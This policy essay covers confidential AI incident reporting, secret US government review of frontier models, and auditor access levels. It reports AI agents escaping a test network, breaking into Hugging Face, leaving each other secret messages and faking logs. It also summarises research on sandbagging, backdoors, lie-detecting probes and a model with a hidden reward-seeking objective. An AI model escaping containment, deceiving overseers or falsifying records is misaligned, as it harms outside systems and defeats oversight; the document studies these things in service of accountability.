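An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Members of the public can file reports too. Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law does not set the same limit for incident reports, although both are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor,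 other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but this part of the law does not limit what the recipients may do with the reports.

From 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised and combined details of incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers may still often be able to guess which one was involved.

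| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Binding requests, with fines | Binding duty to report |
| Public-records protection | FOIA Exemption 4 | Exemptions for confidential and commercial information | Exceptions to EU access rules | Full exemption for these reports |
| Limits on use and sharing | Depend on the agreement | Depend on the agreement | Only data necessary for the task | Must weigh risks before sharing |
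| Deletion | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | When no longer needed | No rule in this part of SB 53 |

The incident channel had its first big test in July 2026 but received no report. While OpenAI was evaluating its AI agents' hacking ability, the agents escaped the test network and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

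The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Most of them require somebody to get hurt.

| Kind of incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission, causing death or injury | No, nobody was reported hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
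| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, summarises the last kind as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards". Under that summary alone, the breach would surely have counted, since the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the statute also requires materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The test was designed to measure hacking, so a regulator could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. Cal OES evidently read the law more narrowly, and a developer deciding whether to report can now do the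 same.

The narrow definition was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting false alarms, but the state may not learn of a dangerous weakness until someone has died. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover breaches by models from Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

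The gap barely delayed the news in this case. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, much sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. But OpenAI chose what to announce, and the gap matters more for incidents that a developer would rather not disclose.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

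A simple amendment would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. This is precise enough to meet the Frontier Model Forum's objection to vague definitions. It also shouldn't overwhelm Cal OES with reports, since OpenAI has counted a little over 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, and only some of them involved other organisations' systems.

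### When governments demand answers

That count comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which shows what can happen when officials stop relying on developers to volunteer information. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported the 80 or so cases to his office (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). They are not confirmed attacks. Bonta said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information about dozens of them (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

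California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

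A coalition of 15 states also called on OpenAI for transparency after the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Members of Congress asked the company for records but got little. Such requests are easy to refuse. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, which a court can enforce, weeks after the state had joined a multi-state letter to the company.

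An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can order companies to hand over documents, and the law exempts what it obtains this way from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. So information that developers are compelled to give the FTC can also stay confidential, at least until the agency goes to court.

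Voluntary disclosure failed most clearly in Australia. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. This included access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. Australian officials needed the warning more than anyone in Washington or Sacramento, because only they could search the portal's records for further damage and repair it, but an SB 53 report would have gone to California. In such cases, a duty to warn the victim promptly would be more useful than another duty to notify the developer's home government.

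Compelling companies to disclose information is usually slow. California's subpoena, for example, arrived about three months after the breach. Officials can also demand only what they know or suspect exists, and companies can fight the demand. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A confidential filing is easier to defend against this objection, because information can remain a trade secret after it is disclosed to an official who must keep it confidential, but not after it is published.

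Voluntary testing can reach a model before release, when a regulator often has no incident to investigate. It makes sense for governments to keep voluntary testing for that purpose and to require developers to report serious incidents. The federal government may require more of these reports. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump created in October 2026, has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

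### Can developers trust the government?

Developers reasonably fear that if they confide in officials, the government will leak the information, use it as a customer or competitor, or punish them for what they reveal.

The bank regulator's stolen email shows that the first fear is realistic. The prison terms officials face for leaking trade secrets, which are the usual reply to this fear, don't deter a foreign hacker. A better safeguard is to let officials examine models and methods without taking copies, so that the government holds less that can be stolen. The reverse problem arises when test questions are classified and the government doesn't want the developer to see them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions CAISI's work with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluations that keep data confidential.

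The second fear is harder to dismiss after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

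The Pentagon was acting as a dissatisfied customer, not punishing Anthropic for anything the company had told CAISI. But CAISI coordinates evaluations with other agencies, including the Pentagon. If Anthropic told CAISI that one of its safeguards was easy to remove, the Pentagon might learn how to remove a restriction it had failed to negotiate away. It could also cite the weakness as evidence that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier.

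Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI and continued to take part in testing during its dispute with the Pentagon. This is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because a company in a dispute with the government may be afraid to refuse another request. Engadget's writer suspects that the other companies signed their agreements partly to avoid similar treatment. If so, those agreements were not fully voluntary.

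The government should limit how it uses the information developers share in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's members already agree to use what they learn about each other's weaknesses only for permitted purposes, and CAISI's agreements could contain a similar list of purposes. Officials who test a model should not help decide what the government buys. An agency in a commercial dispute with the developer should get only the test's conclusion, and only if it needs it. The government should also record who reads each report, because otherwise the developer would find misuse almost impossible to prove.

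These rules would still depend on the government's willingness to obey them. A statute would be stronger than an agreement, because a new director or president couldn't cancel it alone and a developer could ask a court to enforce it. But a court can't undo a disclosure once an official has read it, so a developer that seriously distrusts the government will still want to disclose as little as possible.

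California's lawsuit seems to confirm the third fear. OpenAI told the attorney general about its incidents, and he cited them in a public complaint. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would come to only $200,000 per defendant if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The larger threats are that court orders might force OpenAI to give up profits and change how it works. Another developer might conclude that it should keep fewer records of its failures.

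However, a promise never to use companies' reports against them would be worse, because a developer could then escape responsibility for a breach by reporting it. The PCII rules and the pilots' scheme suggest a better arrangement. If a developer voluntarily reports a near miss that harmed nobody outside the company, regulators should not use the report against it. Reports of serious incidents should be compulsory and give no immunity, though prompt and honest reporting could reduce the penalty. The penalty for hiding an incident must also be larger than what the developer would probably lose by admitting it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

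## When the government's own review rules are secret

Confidential channels protect what a developer tells the government without requiring officials to hide the rules they apply to that information or the decisions they reach. If a developer shows officials a model that can break into power stations, the attacks should stay secret. But officials could say what sort of model they review, how long a review may last and how many reviews ended in a delay, because none of this would help an attacker.

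Bank regulators already keep examiners' findings about a particular bank confidential, but they publish the capital rules and explain what each part of an examiner's rating measures. In its August 2026 statement *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that people outside a bank need to know how regulators define a violation, and that the same is true of AI.

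### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The process would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models qualify.

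Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners". These organisations get the model before the public does so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order classifies the measuring process but does not require the same secrecy for the framework. It also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

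The order gives the government up to 30 days of early access before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. News reports often describe this as the 30 days before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, partners could have it by 31 March, but the public might wait until May. A May draft of the order would have allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

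Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. A White House official told Axios that only developers and researchers who needed the criteria and test methods would get them, and that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it wasn't classified. People familiar with a 4 August meeting told the news outlet Semafor that officials had briefed a handful of companies there and told them the framework would stay unpublished. The officials also said they planned a public event to promote it.

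The government had begun to approve trusted partners before the framework was finished. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations that could use their strongest hacking models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026), roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

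A place on the list is valuable because a bank with early access can find and fix flaws in its software weeks before its competitors can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

### Sixty pages withheld

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

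On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress was working on AI laws of its own.

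Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September, and the government agreed to respond. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the official letter and index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged internal communications |
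| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The grounds for secrecy fit the partner lists better than the framework. Officials drew up those lists from the developers' confidential customer lists, which are a standard example of a trade secret. Publishing the names would also show thieves where to try to repeat the Mythos Preview leak.

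The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official suggested that the framework wasn't classified. The government may have classified some or all of it later, which the rules allow in some circumstances. The cybersecurity law protects threat information that companies share with the government, and it is hard to see how the government's own rules would qualify. Once an agency applies a rule, courts also generally refuse to treat it as internal advice, although the privilege for communications with the president can cover final documents.

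The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, even though a draft the president didn't sign gives nobody any authority. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported politicians' latest demand for answers. By then the White House had also announced a separate, voluntary accord with six companies. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). In early December there was still no sign that the government had published the framework.

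### Would publication spoil the tests?

The best reason for secrecy is that people can cheat on a test they have seen. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory test and cut emissions only during it. A developer could similarly train its model on published hacking exercises, or train it to score just below the threshold while leaving most of its abilities intact.

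After regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency added tests that it didn't describe to carmakers in advance, but it kept the emissions limits public. The government could likewise publish its rules for AI models and keep the test questions secret. Developers are the people most able to cheat, and the White House told several of them about the framework, so keeping it from everyone else does nothing to stop those developers from cheating.

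Secrecy might do more to hinder foreign governments. Suppose the threshold were the ability to take over a particular make of industrial controller. Publishing it would show a hostile state which equipment US officials were worried about, and perhaps which attacks they knew how to detect. But the government could avoid this by publishing a broader description, such as "can attack industrial equipment without human help".

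A Semafor columnist suggested another reason for the secrecy. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on what was coming, which could help it both carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. If the NSA is using early access to find flaws it can exploit for spying, it will want to hide that. But the framework is also supposed to limit how officials use developers' models, and those limits protect companies only if the companies can read them.

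The same columnist doubted that the government was hiding much. He compared AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, when regulators still had decades of learning ahead of them, and concluded that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The framework is seven pages long, too short for a detailed system of tests, which gives his view some support. But if the framework is that unformed, publishing it would do little harm, and outside experts could help improve it. Even a vague framework can have large effects if officials use it to decide which companies get the strongest models first.

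### What outsiders lose

A company that hasn't read the framework can't tell whether its next model will be covered or what it would have to do. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions, although the White House said it was working with many more companies than the three best-known developers.

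The secrecy may matter little to most small companies for now. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the review would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones. A company that intends to publish a powerful model's weights needs to know the rules before release more than OpenAI does, because OpenAI can restrict a model later, while nobody can recall published weights.

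The large developers also gain an advantage over their rivals. They could comment on the draft, and they can plan their releases around a timetable that competitors haven't seen. An investor might reasonably prefer a large developer that knows the rules to a new one that doesn't. The effect is hard to measure because large developers already have more money and better contacts in Washington.

Favouritism is a more serious problem because secrecy makes it almost impossible to detect. Suppose officials clear one developer's model in five days and hold a similar model from a rival for 30. They might have found a real danger in the second model, or they might be punishing the rival for its quarrel with the Pentagon. An outsider who knew the criteria and the reasons for each decision could at least compare the cases. Protect Democracy points out that this administration has already retaliated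 against AI companies for restricting how it could use their technology. The government can also pressure a company that declines a voluntary review. Its export controls in June, for example, kept two Anthropic models offline for 19 days.

Secrecy may hurt American companies abroad. On 3 August five Democratic senators warned that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if an unexplained US process could cut off their access to American ones (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

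### Export controls as a middle course

Export controls show how a government can publish its thresholds and keep its assessments secret. As De Mooy explains, the United States has for decades published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware. The government's methods for assessing the danger stay classified, but a manufacturer can compare its product with the published limits to learn whether it needs a licence.

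Companies do exploit published thresholds. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection slow enough to fall below the limit. The Commerce Department tightened the rule about a year later. Publishing the limits helped Nvidia avoid them, but officials could see how companies were getting around the rule and could correct it.

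AI capabilities are harder to define than chip speeds, because a model's score depends on who tests it and with what tools, while a chip's performance is fixed when it leaves the factory. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, and developers know it in advance. Federal policy once used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. But De Mooy warns that developers can stay just below a threshold, or add dangerous abilities with a little extra training afterwards. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at their past rate, then in 16 months a developer could use a quarter of the computation to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations.

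The government could therefore publish a simple screen for choosing which models to review, and use secret tests to judge how dangerous they are. For example, the screen might cover any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training or that solved more than half of a public set of hacking exercises. (Both figures are illustrative.) The government would then run its classified tests on any model that met either criterion, and could also ask to test a suspicious model that fell just short. The table applies this idea to the rest of the review.

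| Part of the review | What to publish | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | The screen, and broad categories of dangerous ability | Classified test questions and exact scoring |
| How long it lasts | When the clock starts, the maximum period, and what happens when it ends | Nothing |
| Trusted partners | Criteria, number of partners in each industry, and how to apply | Names, at least until general release |
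| Use of the model | Limits on what officials may do with it, and when they must delete material | Flaws that officials find, until someone repairs them |
| Result | Whether the model was cleared, restricted or delayed, and the legal basis | Technical evidence that would help an attacker |
| Appeals | Who hears them, and how often they succeed | The company's confidential evidence |

De Mooy proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop officials from turning a voluntary review into an indefinite ban. It would also force them to decide quickly about a model they didn't yet understand, so they would need an emergency power to extend the review, and would have to give a written reason that a court could examine.

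CAISI has published results before, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But De Mooy notes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. At a minimum, she wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Readers could sometimes guess which developer was involved, as with California's anonymised incident reports, but this is a minor drawback, since customers will usually notice when a major release is late.

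### What Congress can see

Congress can oversee programmes that its members aren't allowed to discuss in public. The House and Senate intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them informed. But members who learn of a problem may be unable to warn the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew from classified information that this was wrong but couldn't say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents.

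For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit briefings to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. These briefings resemble those that congressional leaders received on the Manhattan Project, and members get very little help in judging what they are told. After one such briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in 2005.

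Inspectors general have more time and expertise. They work inside agencies, can read classified records, and report to Congress. But the president can remove them. Trump fired about 17 in January 2025, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

Congress also has its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but it can struggle to get records from the White House. In 2001 the GAO asked which companies had met with Vice President Cheney's energy task force. Cheney refused to say, the GAO sued, and a judge dismissed the case in 2002. As in the present dispute, outsiders wanted to know which companies had influenced a policy written in private.

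None of these bodies appears to have a specific duty to oversee frontier AI review, and responsibility for it is divided. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and could ask about its classified tests, while other committees oversee the Commerce and Treasury departments. Those departments and the NSA have inspectors general, but the National Cyber Director's office, which handles the trusted partner lists, is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. The GAO could examine the whole arrangement if Congress asked, but it might have to fight for the documents again.

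The senators' letter of 3 August suggests that even well-placed members knew little. Mark Warner, who co-wrote the letter, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and therefore one of the eight leaders who receive the most restricted briefings, yet he and his colleagues had to ask what the policy was. They requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which is a sensible form of tiered disclosure. They also called for a review process set out in law.

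Congress could require the administration to give named committees the full framework and the result of every review, and let their cleared staff read both. Rockefeller's experience shows that staff access is essential. The law should also give one inspector general authority over the whole review and require a yearly public summary. Some bills would do part of this. According to De Mooy, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees of serious incidents, although the notices wouldn't cover how officials choose trusted partners.

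Officials might ignore a reporting duty, so De Mooy suggests that if they repeatedly fail to report, the review should lapse unless Congress renews it. Congress already has some leverage of this kind. The June order also set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate how they fix software flaws. In September Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that GOLD EAGLE depended on legal protections due to expire at the end of that month, and that Congress was debating them. Legislators could refuse to renew such protections until they had read the terms on which companies take part.

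## How much access auditors need, and how to give it securely

Congress could use the framework to learn which models the government reviews, but it would still have to rely on the people who test them. Their findings depend heavily on what the developer lets them examine. Testers with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine its internal workings.

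### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to use both.

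At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator sends queries through an interface that the developer controls. Unlike a customer, the evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, switch off its safety filters, and test earlier versions and a helpful-only version. The developer supplies basic information, such as which dangerous topics the training data covered, and makes short statements about its own tests. For example, OpenAI once gave METR an attestation (a formal statement that a fact is true) that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

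AL1 is enough to find out whether a model will readily do something dangerous, such as write working attack code. It can't reliably show that the model is unable to do it, because nobody can try every input. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. AL1 exposes none of the model's internals, but a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a real cyberattack.

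AL2 adds partial access to the internals, often called grey-box access. The evaluator sees log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each token, and can use them to calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. If a few examples get the model to do something it had seemed unable to do, it probably had most of the ability already. AL2 therefore lets the evaluator better estimate the worst a model could do.

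The log-probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of information to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They didn't get the rest of the weights, but they learned the models' hidden dimension, which OpenAI had not published. The evaluator's notes are sensitive too, because a list of ways to defeat the safety filters would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

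At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access, including the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The developer also hands over a breakdown of the training data, full reports of its own tests, and the safety filters. With these, the evaluator can look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. The evaluator can also check whether the company reported its own tests fairly. AL3 exposes the most, because an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, or a rival could copy how the developer selects its data. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

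They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days is considered enough for most evaluations, but in 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access is of little use in a week because evaluators need time to build tests that use it.

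Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can't replace another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. If they are right, a developer that refuses white-box access can't make up for it by offering another kind.

### What deeper access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internals each probe received (access), how many queries it could use (data), and how large it was (compute). They ran every combination 64 times.

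A neural network's hidden layers are the layers between its input and its output. The probes first used only the output, then added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
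| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Reply, summary of log-probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Deeper access reduced the average error of the probes' estimates by only 0.01 to 0.03, while larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them needs little else to estimate it.

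In the manipulation task, the developer cheats. For example, when the auditor asks about one job applicant, the developer might return the model's answer about a similar applicant whom the model treats differently. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the probability that a probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

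Probes that received only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. Using more than 100 queries per model helped little. A "yes" looks the same for every applicant, but the layer nearest the input probably retains traces of whose details the model received.

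The simulated developer also tried to avoid detection by choosing substitutes about which the model was equally confident. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes by a simpler method that ignored confidence, almost every swap could be caught from the raw score alone. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on how hard the developer tries to deceive them.

The lie detection task used recorded conversations in which the models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one, Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of food. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction to lie. The first hidden layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 conversations.

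Data could partly replace access here. Without access to hidden layers, increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 raised the average score from about 0.73 to 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. So a developer that wanted to keep its hidden layers secret could almost make up the difference by offering 30 times as much data, though the best results needed both. The effect varied between models, and on Mistral, more data could fully make up for the missing layers.

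But the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most access and data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, and the model deliberately chose a wrong answer. This is closer to what a safety auditor wants to catch than a false claim about Bishkek, but the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More access made the scores slightly worse here, perhaps because the probes had fitted one kind of lie too closely.

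These were simulated audits in which the researchers already knew the right answers. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five input numbers each, and the language models all had open weights and at most 72 billion parameters. A human auditor can also follow a hunch or interview staff, which a small probe can't do. Better methods might get more out of the same access, so the scores show the least an auditor could achieve with it.

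The experiments don't refute Charnock and colleagues either, because they didn't test access to weights, training data or fine-tuning, or include a search for backdoors. A regulator can apply the main lesson, which is to decide what the auditor has to find out before choosing the access, but shouldn't copy any of the numbers into a rule. For example, auditors who want to know how a model treats its users may need more queries before they need its internals. Those who suspect cheating need evidence that is harder to fake than an output.

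### A model with a hidden objective

Some questions are about why a model behaves as it does. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score well with the system that graded its answers in training, including things the grader rewarded only by mistake. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model in an auditing game.

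The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The training data was valuable because it included documents describing the grader's mistakes, which the fourth team could not read.

The game suggests that an auditor who wants to know a model's real goals should see how the developer trained it. One failed team isn't much evidence, though, since it might have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

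### Rooms, borrowed machines and supervised queries

The simplest way for an auditor to examine weights and training data without taking a copy is to work on the developer's machines. Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room" in which the auditor uses a remote desktop with no connection to outside networks. The developer disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys that protect the weights, the auditor has to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

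*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already use "clean teams" during mergers. These teams read the other company's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor who had studied one developer's training methods could likewise avoid working for its rivals for a while. A secure room still protects weights much better than algorithmic secrets, which an auditor can memorise.

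Having auditors work at the developer's offices can keep information from leaving the building, but it doesn't guarantee deep access, because the developer still chooses what they can examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

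With supervised queries, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the auditor queries the model remotely. The developer can limit how many queries the auditor makes and how long access lasts. Apollo Research worked under such a limit when it read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. A limit makes it harder to copy a model through distillation, but a low one can spoil the audit. At 1,000 queries a day, the 30,000 queries needed to find a one-in-10,000 behaviour would take a month.

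Supervised queries are cheap and already common, but the developer can read the auditor's questions and train its next model on them, and the auditor can't be sure which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the audited model is the same as the public one by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs. That would catch a careless substitution but might miss one the developer had worked to hide.

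### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave addresses both weaknesses. It is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and encrypts its data in memory, so that normally even the machine's owner can't read it. An auditor can then test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the tests.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a procedure for this. In simplified form, it works as follows:

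1. The enclave starts up from a known piece of software and creates a public key and a private key.
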